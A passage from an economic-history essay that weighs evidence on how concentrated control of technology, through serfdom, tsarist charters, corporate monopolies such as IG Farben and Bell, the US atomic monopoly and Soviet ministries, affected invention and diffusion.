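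This evidence of harm supports the general argument much better than anything about railways does. But it concerns control of people and land, which kept most people poorer without anyone needing to block new machines.

The reform also bears on Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that nobody can credibly promise to compensate a ruling group. When peasants bought their land, the state advanced 80 percent of the price and collected it from them over 49 years, so landlords did not have to trust the peasants to keep paying. Many landlords received little of the money because the state first deducted their existing debts to it, but the method at least shows that a government can pay a powerful group in advance to give up its privileges.

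### The tsar's signature

After 1861 the Russian government wanted industry, but the tsar kept control over who could form a large company. By about 1870, firms in Britain, France and Germany could become corporations by registering under general rules. A Russian firm needed the tsar to sign its charter, which was slow and expensive. This mattered because a corporation can raise money from strangers, who know they cannot lose more than they put in. A mill owner who needs 500,000 roubles for new engines can sell 5,000 shares at 100 roubles each.

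*Factory Productivity and the Concession System of Incorporation in Late Imperial Russia* (Gregg 2020) examines what firms gained from a charter. Its data, published as the *Imperial Russian Factory Database, 1894-1908* (2020), come from manufacturing censuses in 1894, 1900 and 1908. They include each factory's industry, province, type of owner, workers and revenue, and let researchers follow the same factory over time.

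Factories owned by corporations were larger, more productive and more mechanised than other factories. Part of the reason is that productive factories were more likely to incorporate in the first place, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect of a charter. Gregg therefore also compared factories before and after they incorporated, and found that they added machine power afterwards. This suggests that Russian factories would have had more machines if incorporation had been easier. The evidence is weaker than a reform that suddenly opened incorporation to everyone would provide, because owners who applied for charters were probably planning to expand anyway.

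*Factory Productivity and the Concession System of Incorporation in Late Imperial Russia: A Comment on Gregg* disputes these results. It alleges a significant number of mistakes in the underlying data and argues that the comparison between corporations and other firms is unfair because they differed in other ways. The second objection weakens the simple comparison somewhat, but applies less to the figures that follow the same factory over time. Errors in the data could affect both sets of results.

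It is also unclear how much industry the tsars blocked. Gregg counts over 4,000 firms that incorporated between 1700 and 1914, so the tsars did not keep corporations out. The charter system worked more like a tax on incorporation, which small firms could least afford. The factory censuses cannot show how many owners gave up on a charter, or never opened a factory, because of the cost.

### Did lobbying slow technology in other countries?

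Russia and the Habsburg Empire are only two cases, and their rulers differed from others in many ways. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn could not measure lobbying directly, so they looked for a pattern that it should produce.

The telegraph cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so couriers could not compete with it even with politicians' help. The telephone was a smaller improvement over the telegraph, so a telegraph company might keep its customers for some years if it could persuade the government to restrict telephones. A country with corrupt courts that adopts both inventions late may simply be poor. If it adopts the telegraph on time but the telephone late, poverty is a less likely reason and lobbying a more likely one.

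Comin and Hobijn found that new technologies with a close competitor spread more slowly where legislators had more freedom to pass regulations, courts were less effective, the country was less democratic or the military was in power. Each of these conditions mattered significantly less for technologies without a close competitor. Their estimates account for income, schooling, electricity production and each technology's normal course over time.

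In a 2006 draft, Comin and Hobijn illustrate the argument with railways in China. Owners of river boats, and officials who profited from shipping tax rice by canal, had reason to keep railways out. The authorities refused permits or insisted on Chinese-made parts, and opponents blew up bridges. At the end of the nineteenth century China had 829 km of track, while Spain, about one-nineteenth the size, had thirteen times as much. Spain's government was about as undemocratic as China's for part of that time, but Spain lacked navigable rivers, so it had no boat owners to lobby against trains.

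The design is clever, and it deals with poverty better than a simple comparison between countries does. It has several weaknesses:

- The measure of how well courts worked is an average for 1980–83, which the study applies to the whole period. A country's courts in 1982 may say little about its courts in 1850.
- Comin and Hobijn had to judge which technologies had close competitors. The draft counts industrial robots, which raised productivity up to fourfold, as far ahead of what they replaced, but it counts aeroplanes, which were four or five times as fast, as close to their predecessors. They report that the results do not depend on any single technology.
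- Most of the 23 countries are rich today. Places where blocking did the most lasting damage may be missing.

The results also support a different theory from Acemoglu and Robinson's. Boat owners and telegraph companies were economic losers that worked through whoever held power. In 2000 Acemoglu and Robinson doubted that such groups could stop a major technology. Comin and Hobijn's model is compatible with that doubt, because it assumes that the new technology is always adopted eventually and covers only how long that takes. In England, canal owners helped defeat the first bill for a railway between Liverpool and Manchester in 1825, but Parliament passed a new one the following year.

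## Corporate monopolies that were forced open, 1917–1984

Comin and Hobijn had to infer lobbying from how fast technologies spread. Governments have occasionally provided more direct evidence about narrow control by ending it, which lets economists see what other inventors do next. The best-studied cases are the German chemical industry and the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network. Both were among the most inventive businesses in the world, so opening them up risked doing more harm than good.

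### How the comparison works

Like the research on Russian serfdom, the studies of these cases mostly use difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in places or fields that a reform affected to different degrees. Suppose the government makes the owners of dye patents share them, and new dye patents rise from 100 to 160 a year. If new patents for paints, which the government left alone, rise from 100 to 130, the estimated effect of the policy is only 30 of the 60 extra dye patents.

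That is correct only if dyes and paints would otherwise have grown at the same pace. Researchers can check whether they did so before the intervention, but not whether they would have gone on doing so. The method has other weak points too:

- Something else may affect the same fields at the same time. Both German cases followed a world war.
- The intervention may affect the comparison field. If paint makers learn from the dye patents, paint patents rise as well and the method understates the gain. If chemists leave paints to work on dyes, it overstates the gain.
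- Firms may patent more without inventing more, and a rise in patents does not show that wages rose or prices fell.
- The method misses anything that affects all fields equally. Companies everywhere might invest less because they fear that the government will take their patents next.

### German chemical patents after the First World War

German firms received 70 percent of the US patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 Congress let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort, and a week before the armistice it confiscated all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then sold licences at below-market rates, and by 1926 it had licensed 727 chemical patents to 326 American firms. This was an extreme form of compulsory licensing, because the German owners had no say and lost their patents.

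*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divides organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow subclasses, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. After the war, American inventors took out about 0.15 more patents a year in a licensed subclass than comparison with other subclasses would predict. The average subclass had 0.6 patents a year. The paper estimates the overall increase at about 20 percent.

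The foundation granted most licences by 1922, but the full increase appeared only in the early 1930s, because American firms were allowed to make German products but did not know how. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's machines as well as its patents and still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. BASF's patents on making ammonia gave the temperatures and pressures in detail but left out how to prepare the catalysts. Such know-how can keep a technology limited to a few firms after the legal barriers have gone.

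The war had also shut out German competitors, which might have encouraged American inventors even without licences. But French inventors, who also faced less German competition but could not use the licences, did not patent more in the licensed subclasses. American firms also chose which patents to license and might have picked fields that were about to grow, but they tended to pick fields where American inventors had been weak. When Moser and Voena based the estimate on all the patents that firms could have licensed, the estimated effect of each licence was larger.

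The patent office files each patent under a primary subclass and often under several others. In another check, which counts only primary subclasses, the increase falls to 8 percent and is no longer statistically significant, although subclasses with more licences still gained significantly more. The licences probably helped American inventors, but the 20 percent estimate may be too high.

Compulsory licensing does not seem to have discouraged German inventors, although the usual objection is that it discourages people whose patents the government takes. German inventors received 353 US patents in 1930, up from 259 in 1911. Baten, Bianchi and Moser also found that invention within Germany rose by 28 percent in the fields where the United States had licensed German patents. Moser and Voena suggest that the damage to incentives may be small when licensing is a single response to an emergency.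 A company that expected to lose its patents every few years might well behave differently.

### The break-up of IG Farben

In 1925 several of the largest German chemical companies, including Bayer and BASF, merged to form IG Farben. The company accounted for up to 16.5 percent of all chemical patents by German inventors. It became essential to the Nazi war economy and used slave labour at Auschwitz. The Allies seized it in 1945.

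By 1952 the Allies had divided IG Farben into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller firms, mostly along the borders of the occupation zones. According to Müller, in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, American officials wanted a German democracy free from the influence of domestic business. These political motives are useful to economists because the Allies did not choose the new structure based on which technologies were about to grow quickly.

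*Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben* (Poege, 2022) compares 135 classes of chemical technology by how much the break-up reduced concentration in each. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of patents. If IG Farben had 60 percent of the patents in a class, it contributed 60², or 3,600 points. Three successors with 20 percent each would contribute 3 × 20², or 1,200, reducing the index by 2,400. Poege used inventors' pre-war addresses to work out which successor would have owned each patent.

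The more and less exposed classes had similar trends until 1952 and then diverged. In the main estimate, a class where the concentration index fell by 200 points had 77 percent more patenting than a class where it did not fall. This number is hard to take literally because the model assumes that patenting rises with the logarithm of the fall in concentration, so even a trivial fall of 20 points would raise patenting by about 38 percent.

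A second measure is based only on how IG Farben's own patents in a class were divided among the successors. It seems safer because it excludes how heavily IG Farben had invested in the class, which might reflect how promising the class was. On that measure, a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) raised patenting by about 20 percent.

Some of the early increase probably came from firms patenting things they would previously have left unpatented, rather than from new invention, because the number of patents jumped immediately after the break-up while their average quality dropped. Quality recovered within a few years and the increase continued. The result holds when Poege adjusts for bomb damage, the dismantling of factories and the division of Germany, though no adjustment can fully separate the effects of the break-up from the aftermath of the war.

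Most of the additional patents came from German firms that had never belonged to IG Farben. Poege's comparison of individual firms shows that those that gained most had worked on the same technologies as IG Farben. After accounting for that, selling the same products as IG Farben made little difference. This suggests that firms mainly learned from the research of IG Farben's successors, which also expanded. The case is therefore better evidence that concentration held back invention than that IG Farben deliberately stopped its rivals.

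Some evidence also suggests that customers gained. Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, notes that after the break-up more suppliers entered the market and prices fell.

### Freeing Bell's patents in 1956

In the 1950s the Bell System, a group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), controlled almost every stage of the American telephone business. Its operating companies owned or controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. They bought their equipment from the group's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which used technology from the group's research arm, Bell Labs.

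In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. The Department of Defense considered Bell vital to national security and lobbied hard against the breakup. A 1956 consent decree settled the case and left the company whole, but required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents.

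Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on Bell's work after the decree. A new patent cites the earlier patents it draws on, so they compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to closely matched patents from other companies. Their 2017 working paper reports that other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations, in the first five years. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, and those by large, old companies by only about 6 percent. Large companies had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the decree.

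None of this increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Free patents were of little use there because Bell also controlled the telephone network and was the main buyer of equipment. Suppose a small firm used Bell's patents to make a telephone for $12 that was as good as Western Electric's at $15. The Bell operating companies would still buy from Western Electric. The firm could not sell to households either, because, as VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* explains, those companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. But a firm that used Bell's transistor patents to make radios could sell them in any shop.

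More than half of Bell's patents had their main use in industries where Bell did not compete. Bell had little reason to shut anyone out of those industries, yet inventors made more use of the patents once they were free. Evidently, the cost and trouble of getting a licence can slow other inventors even when the owner isn't trying to block a rival.

Bell built less on its own patents after 1956, though the decline was smaller than the increase elsewhere. This mild reaction is weak evidence of how other companies would respond, because regulators allowed Bell a set rate of return on its investments. It therefore did not depend on patents for its income the way a drug company does.

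### What Bell's monopoly paid for

The argument for leaving Bell alone was that its monopoly paid for extraordinary research. In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, including about one in a hundred American scientists and engineers. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954, and founded information theory, the mathematics of communication, in 1948. Work at Bell Labs has earned nine Nobel Prizes.

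A company with most of a market has good reason to do this kind of research. Suppose a better amplifier would save the American telephone industry $10 million a year and cost the equivalent of $2 million a year to develop. A company with 85 percent of the market would save $8.5 million a year, but one with 5 percent would save only $500,000 and would lose money on the research unless it could sell the invention to the others. Bell was also so large and varied that it could expect to use many discoveries it couldn't predict.

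Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt made a related argument in their theory of growth, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992). In the model, firms do research because a successful inventor earns monopoly profits until someone invents something better. Suppose a project costs $8 million and has a one in ten chance of success. If success would bring $100 million in profit, the project is worth $10 million on average and the firm goes ahead. If competition would cut the profit to $60 million, the project is worth only $6 million and the firm drops it. Like Schumpeter, Aghion and Howitt conclude that firms innovate less when they expect to earn less from it. But the model doesn't imply that more profit is always better for society, because some of an inventor's profit is taken from the previous inventor.

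Bell was an odd example of this theory. No rival inventor was likely to take over its telephone network, and regulation limited its profits whether or not it invented anything. Its research budget depended more on secure income from telephone customers than on the hope of a prize.

The transistor also became so useful partly because Bell let other companies use it. Watzinger and colleagues find that the antitrust suit sped up its spread. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry, because it led Bell to license its technology freely. The transistor is good evidence that a secure monopoly can produce a great invention, but not that the public would have benefited as much if the monopoly had controlled its use.

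### The break-up of Bell in 1984

After 1956 Bell still controlled the local networks, and competitors complained that it used this control to keep them out of long-distance service and equipment. The government sued again in 1974. Under a settlement that took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional firms. The new firms had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms and could not make equipment.

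They soon began to buy from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Over roughly the same period, the number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison would predict, an increase of 19 percent (95 percent interval: 7 to 31 percent). Inventors also worked on a wider range of approaches, and the industry spent more on research, so the increase probably reflected more innovation and not just more patent filing.

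Bell's own patents fell by 24 percent, or about 107 a year, but that was only a tenth of the overall increase, and the number of its most important inventions did not fall. However, the estimates of the overall increase stop at 1990, which is too early to judge the loss of any basic research. If Bell had dropped a project as fundamental as the transistor in 1985, the effect on other inventors might not have appeared for decades.

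Digital electronics also advanced rapidly in the 1980s, which may have helped telephone technology more than the comparison fields. Regulators had ruled in 1968 that customers could attach other companies' equipment to Bell's network, and some of the later growth may have been a delayed result of that ruling. Watzinger and Schnitzer argue that changes in regulation and patent law are unlikely to explain the increase. They found a similar effect after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, with patents in oil technologies rising by 15 percent compared with other fields. Standard Oil had controlled the transport of oil much as Bell controlled local telephone lines.

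The two Bell cases together are stronger evidence that Bell blocked rivals than either case alone. In 1956 the government opened Bell's patents but not its network, and invention in telecommunications did not increase. When the government opened the network in 1984, invention did increase. Bell therefore seems to have kept rivals out through its network rather than its patents. This doesn't mean that governments should break up every company with a similar advantage. Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves warn, in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), that a break-up can be enormously costly and makes sense only if no less costly remedy would work. Regulators had tried such remedies on Bell for more than sixty years.

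### The inverted U

More competition may not always encourage invention, even if it did after these interventions. Early growth models such as Aghion and Howitt's predicted that competition would reduce innovation, while studies by Stephen Nickell (1996) and others found that it went with more innovation or faster productivity growth. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tried to reconcile the two in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, arguing that innovation first rises as competition increases and then falls.

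The explanation depends on whether rivals are level or one has fallen behind. Suppose two firms have equally good technology, and either would earn about 100 a year if it got ahead. With little competition, they avoid price wars and earn 40 each, so getting ahead would add about 60. With fierce competition, they earn only 5 each, so getting ahead would add about 95. Competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate, because it reduces what they earn by staying level.

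A firm that has fallen behind has different incentives. Suppose it earns nothing now, and its next innovation would only bring it level with the leader. Catching up is worth 40 when competition is weak and 5 when competition is fierce, so competition discourages the firm from innovating.

The shape of the curve depends on which of the two situations is more common. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms are comfortable and stay that way, so in most industries more competition would increase innovation. When competition is fierce, evenly matched firms try hard to get ahead and one soon does. Most industries then have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition reduces innovation.

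Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the US patents of British firms, measuring competition by firms' profit margins. Later studies have only partly supported it. In *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (2012), Juan Correa re-examined the British data and found that the relationship changed in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals. Before the change, more competition went with more innovation, but afterwards there was no clear relationship. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggests the results differ because British rivals were closer to each other in technology than American ones, which would fit the theory but not a single curve for all countries.

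Research on mergers, the reverse of break-ups, is also mixed. Poege cites one study in which innovation fell by about 30 percent at the merged firms and about 7 percent at their competitors, and another that found no effect.

The theory is therefore more useful than the curve, because it explains why industries can respond differently to competition, whereas nobody can use the curve to determine the right amount of competition. The theory also fits the break-ups of IG Farben and Bell fairly well, since both companies had faced little competition in many of their fields. The gains from those break-ups are weak grounds for expecting similar gains where several firms already compete hard.

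### Companies with political friends

Unlike these models of competition, the one in Akcigit and colleagues' study of Italian firms from 1993 to 2014 allows a firm to protect its position through politics. The firm can spend money on innovation or on connections that reduce the burden of bureaucracy, and connections become more attractive as it grows. Suppose permit delays cost a firm 2 percent of its revenue, and it can prevent them by employing a local councillor for €50,000 a year. That isn't worthwhile for a firm with revenue of €1 million, which would save only €20,000, but it is for a firm with revenue of €10 million, which would save €200,000.

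This helps to explain why Italy's market leaders had more connections but innovated less. However, successful firms might attract politicians rather than grow because of them. The study therefore compared firms that employed politicians from the winning and losing parties in close local elections, where a handful of votes decided, almost by chance, which firms gained influence. Here too, connected firms grew without becoming more productive.

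The Italian evidence concerns local politicians and everyday advantages, whereas Bell had allies in the federal government. The Department of Defense helped save it from a break-up in 1956. In 1981 the department tried again, with support from the Reagan administration, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to give way. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, Bell is the only monopolist that the US government has broken up in the past century under the section of the law that bans monopolisation.

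The German companies had no such protection. The United States took their patents as enemy property, and the Allies divided IG Farben while occupying Germany. The monopolies that governments have opened may therefore be unusual, because a company that important can usually find someone in power to defend it.

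## Government monopolies of atomic energy and computing, 1945–1991

Governments could break up IG Farben and Bell because they had authority over both companies, but nobody has the same authority over a government. From 1946 the US government was the only lawful producer of atomic weapons and fuel in the country, and until 1949 no other state had the bomb. The Soviet government controlled almost all of its country's industry, including computers, but it never managed to build a national computer network despite trying for decades.

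### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress handed the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. The new rules covered almost everything a rival would need:

- The commission owned all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who mined uranium needed a licence to sell it.
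- Only the commission could own plants that made fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to supply a bomb.
- Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and compensated the owners.
- Secrecy covered the use of fissionable material to generate power as well as the design of weapons. Passing on secrets in order to injure the United States could bring the death penalty.

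According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information.

Congress also declared that atomic energy should strengthen "free competition in private enterprise", and told the commission to refuse licences that would help private monopolies. This had little effect on electricity generation, because the commission could not license any commercial activity that produced fissionable material. A uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so no private company could own one to generate power. The commission could, however, give hospitals and laboratories radioactive by-products, which were useless for bombs.

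### The end of sharing with Britain

British scientists had worked on the bomb before the Manhattan Project began, and Britain and the United States pooled their efforts under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. According to a State Department memorandum by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after the war, and in November 1945 President Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation". But when Britain asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that the promise applied only to basic science.

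The 1946 Act banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Congress learned of the wartime agreement with Britain only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

American officials worried that an enemy might overrun or bomb a plutonium plant in Britain. Roitto (2015) suggests that they also used atomic policy against Britain to improve America's position after the war. The two motives are hard to separate. The Quebec Agreement had already let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get.

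Britain had bargaining power because it and the United States split new uranium ore equally, and British stocks piled up while American plants ran short. In January 1948 the United States agreed to share information in certain areas, and afterwards it got most of the ore. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, when the United States had much less information left to withhold.

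### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee set up by the State Department proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international body. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. In his speech, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium supplies, run every plant capable of making bomb material, license safer activities, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. The plan would therefore have moved narrow control from one government to an international agency.

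Two of the plan's conditions mattered most to the Soviet Union. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

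In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme. Stalin's early start makes it doubtful that sharing the secret in 1946 would have prevented an arms race, though some American officials had argued in 1945 that keeping it would cause one.

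### How much did denial slow other countries?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soviet spies had supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) suggests that without the spies the test might have come in 1951 or 1952. Even perfect secrecy would probably have extended the monopoly by only a few years, because the Soviet Union was a large industrial country determined to catch up.

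France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was meant to prevent any more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, and the other members promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they were to get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

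In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The smaller number is encouraging, but it does not show how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty or secrecy contributed, because many countries may never have wanted the bomb.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) uses data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to test whether outside help affects a country's chances of acquiring nuclear weapons. He counts three kinds of "sensitive" assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, large supplies of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that could make such material. He excludes help with uranium mining or ordinary reactors, as well as exchanges of scientists.

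In the main estimate, a country that had received such help was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as a similar country that had not. If the yearly chance without help were 0.1 percent, the chance over thirty years would be about 3 percent without help and about 21 percent with it.

There are good reasons to expect a large effect. Designs for enrichment plants are secret, and even a good design leaves engineers with a lot to learn, much as BASF's patents left out how to prepare the catalysts. A gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium, spins at about 300 metres per second, and beginners struggle to keep it from crashing. Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991, spent billions of dollars and never built a bomb. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958. France then built Israel a larger reactor and a plutonium plant, and by 1967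 Israel had a weapon.

The size of the effect is very uncertain, though. Only nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 percent range from roughly 2 to 28 times the risk. Suppliers may also have picked countries that were going to try hardest anyway. When Kroenig looks only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, help multiplies the risk by about four instead of eight. He also presents Egypt as a country that failed because nobody would help it, but his own list of cases has France assisting Egypt with plutonium reprocessing in 1980.

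A country's own industry mattered even more than help from abroad. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to acquire the bomb as a similar country below that level. Denial therefore probably worked better against countries with little industry than against the great powers that the United States feared most.

Control also weakened as more countries shared it. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960, China helped Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006. Kroenig's later book, *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that suppliers mostly wanted to constrain an enemy by helping its rivals, not to earn money.

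The treaty's bargain over peaceful technology may also have helped nuclear weapons spread. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. The political scientist Nicholas Miller disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a civilian programme adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also attracts scrutiny and leaves the country with more to lose from sanctions. Both effects seem real, and which is larger probably depends on how much a government wants the bomb.

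### Private reactors after 1954

Congress ended part of the monopoly in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private companies own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel, which companies could not legally own until 1964.

The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. By then the Soviet Union had been feeding a little nuclear electricity into its grid for more than three years, and Britain had opened a much larger station in 1956. The Soviet and British reactors also belonged to state monopolies, and the British station's main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. No country left atomic energy open to private firms from the start, so there is no good comparison for judging whether the American monopoly caused the delay.

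American utilities ordered few reactors until the mid-1960s, although they had been free to build them since 1954, which suggests that the earlier ban on private reactors was not the main obstacle. Coal was cheap, and companies feared the cost of an accident, so in 1957 Congress allowed the government to limit their liability and pay part of any damages. The version of the law on govinfo lists encouraging "the development of the atomic energy industry" as one of its aims. Since the industry needed this much encouragement even after the ban ended, it probably would not have built much in 1948 had it been allowed to.

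The ban lasted eight years but probably delayed civilian power by less than that. Secrecy may have had a more lasting effect on which reactors companies built. Shippingport's design came out of the navy's work on ship and submarine propulsion, and most later American reactors were of the same broad type. If more engineers had been free to work on reactors in the 1940s, a different type might have become standard, though nobody knows whether it would have been cheaper or safer.

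### The Soviet computer network

By 1960 about 3 million Soviet officials were trying to keep track of a planned economy. In the early 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed a network to help them, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) describes a plan to connect some 20,000 computers at factories and other production sites to hundreds of regional centres and a hub in Moscow. The network would take thirty years to build and cost 20 billion roubles.

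Colonel Anatoly Kitov had earlier proposed that military computer centres process economic data in peacetime. The proposal failed because, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the military did not want to share its facilities.

Glushkov took his plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. He expected support from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, but both were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal that allowed computers at production sites but no network between them. Glushkov's plan would have strengthened a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration. The P2P Foundation's *OGAS* reports that Garbuzov saw the plan as a threat to his ministry. Much of the story comes from Glushkov's own recollections, and he had reason to blame Garbuzov.

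Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, attributes the failure to this kind of infighting. He argues that Soviet ministries competed without effective rules, while the American network ARPANET, which made its first connection in 1969, grew out of government funding and cooperation between researchers. He rejects censorship and technological backwardness as explanations, and points out that the Soviet military had working networks.

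The ministries' behavior in the 1970s supports him. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) reports that each ministry built its own computer system, incompatible with the others, because none wanted to share information or decisions. Factory managers had a similar motive. A manager who had reported 900 tractors but built 800 would not want officials in Moscow to see the assembly line's count. A declassified CIA report predicted resistance to integrated computing partly because it would leave little room for "error or obfuscation".

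Peters is less convincing on technology. A military network linking a limited number of sites is much easier to build than one linking 20,000 civilian sites. The dissertation *Technological Reflections* points out that networks needed hardware, software, training and telecommunications from all over the country, which no single ministry could supply. Reynolds doubts that the computers of the time could have processed so much data. A hostile review in Furtherfield calls Peters' thesis "specious" and says the book has too little on how the projects ran.

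Garbuzov's counterproposal looks like blocking, because it was an identifiable act that stopped a technology and he had a position to protect. It is much less clear that the network would have worked. A smaller one probably could have, so it may be fairest to say that the ministries blocked a first attempt at a network whose full version was unrealistic.

The OGAS case fits Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of political losers, but not their model of a single ruler who weighs the risks. Brezhnev and Kosygin apparently favoured the plan, or at least did not fear it, but officials below them defeated it, much as powerful groups defeated Selim III's reforms. The case is also a poor test of whether Soviet rulers feared giving the public computers, because only authorised users would have had access to OGAS, so it offered dissidents very little.

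Narrow control probably did matter in another way, because a single hostile minister can do a lot of damage when one body controls all the money and equipment, even if the people at the top don't want to block anything. AT&T rejected the engineer Paul Baran's design for a new kind of network in the 1960s, but the Pentagon's research agency could still pay for ARPANET. Once the Politburo had turned Glushkov down, he had no one else to turn to.

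### When a technology is too dangerous to spread

The best argument for narrow control is that a single misuse of some technologies could kill millions of people. Few people would want every country, let alone every company, to have atomic bombs. Keeping such a technology in a few hands may be worth a large loss of competition and invention, even if those who control it are neither generous nor efficient.

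If each nuclear-armed state had a 0.02 percent chance each year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be about 9 percent with nine such states and about 22 percent with 25. This calculation assumes that new nuclear states are as careful as old ones and that their risks are independent. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear states might make war less likely, because each would be afraid to attack the others. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent both with his view and with the view that more nuclear states increase the risk. Narrow control is not safe in itself, since the United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, did so when no other country had them.

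Even if the danger is real, control has to be possible at a tolerable cost. Baruch's speech relied on several features of atomic weapons:

- There was no adequate defence. If there had been one, countries could have protected themselves instead of trying to stop the bomb from spreading.
- Bombs needed uranium or thorium, so inspectors could follow the ore. Baruch called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan".
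- Making bomb material took large plants. If only the Authority could run them, anyone else's plant would be an obvious warning.
- Cheating took time. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant might need about 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret.
- One could separate most dangerous activities from useful ones, so hospitals could have radioactive tracers without anyone getting a bomb.

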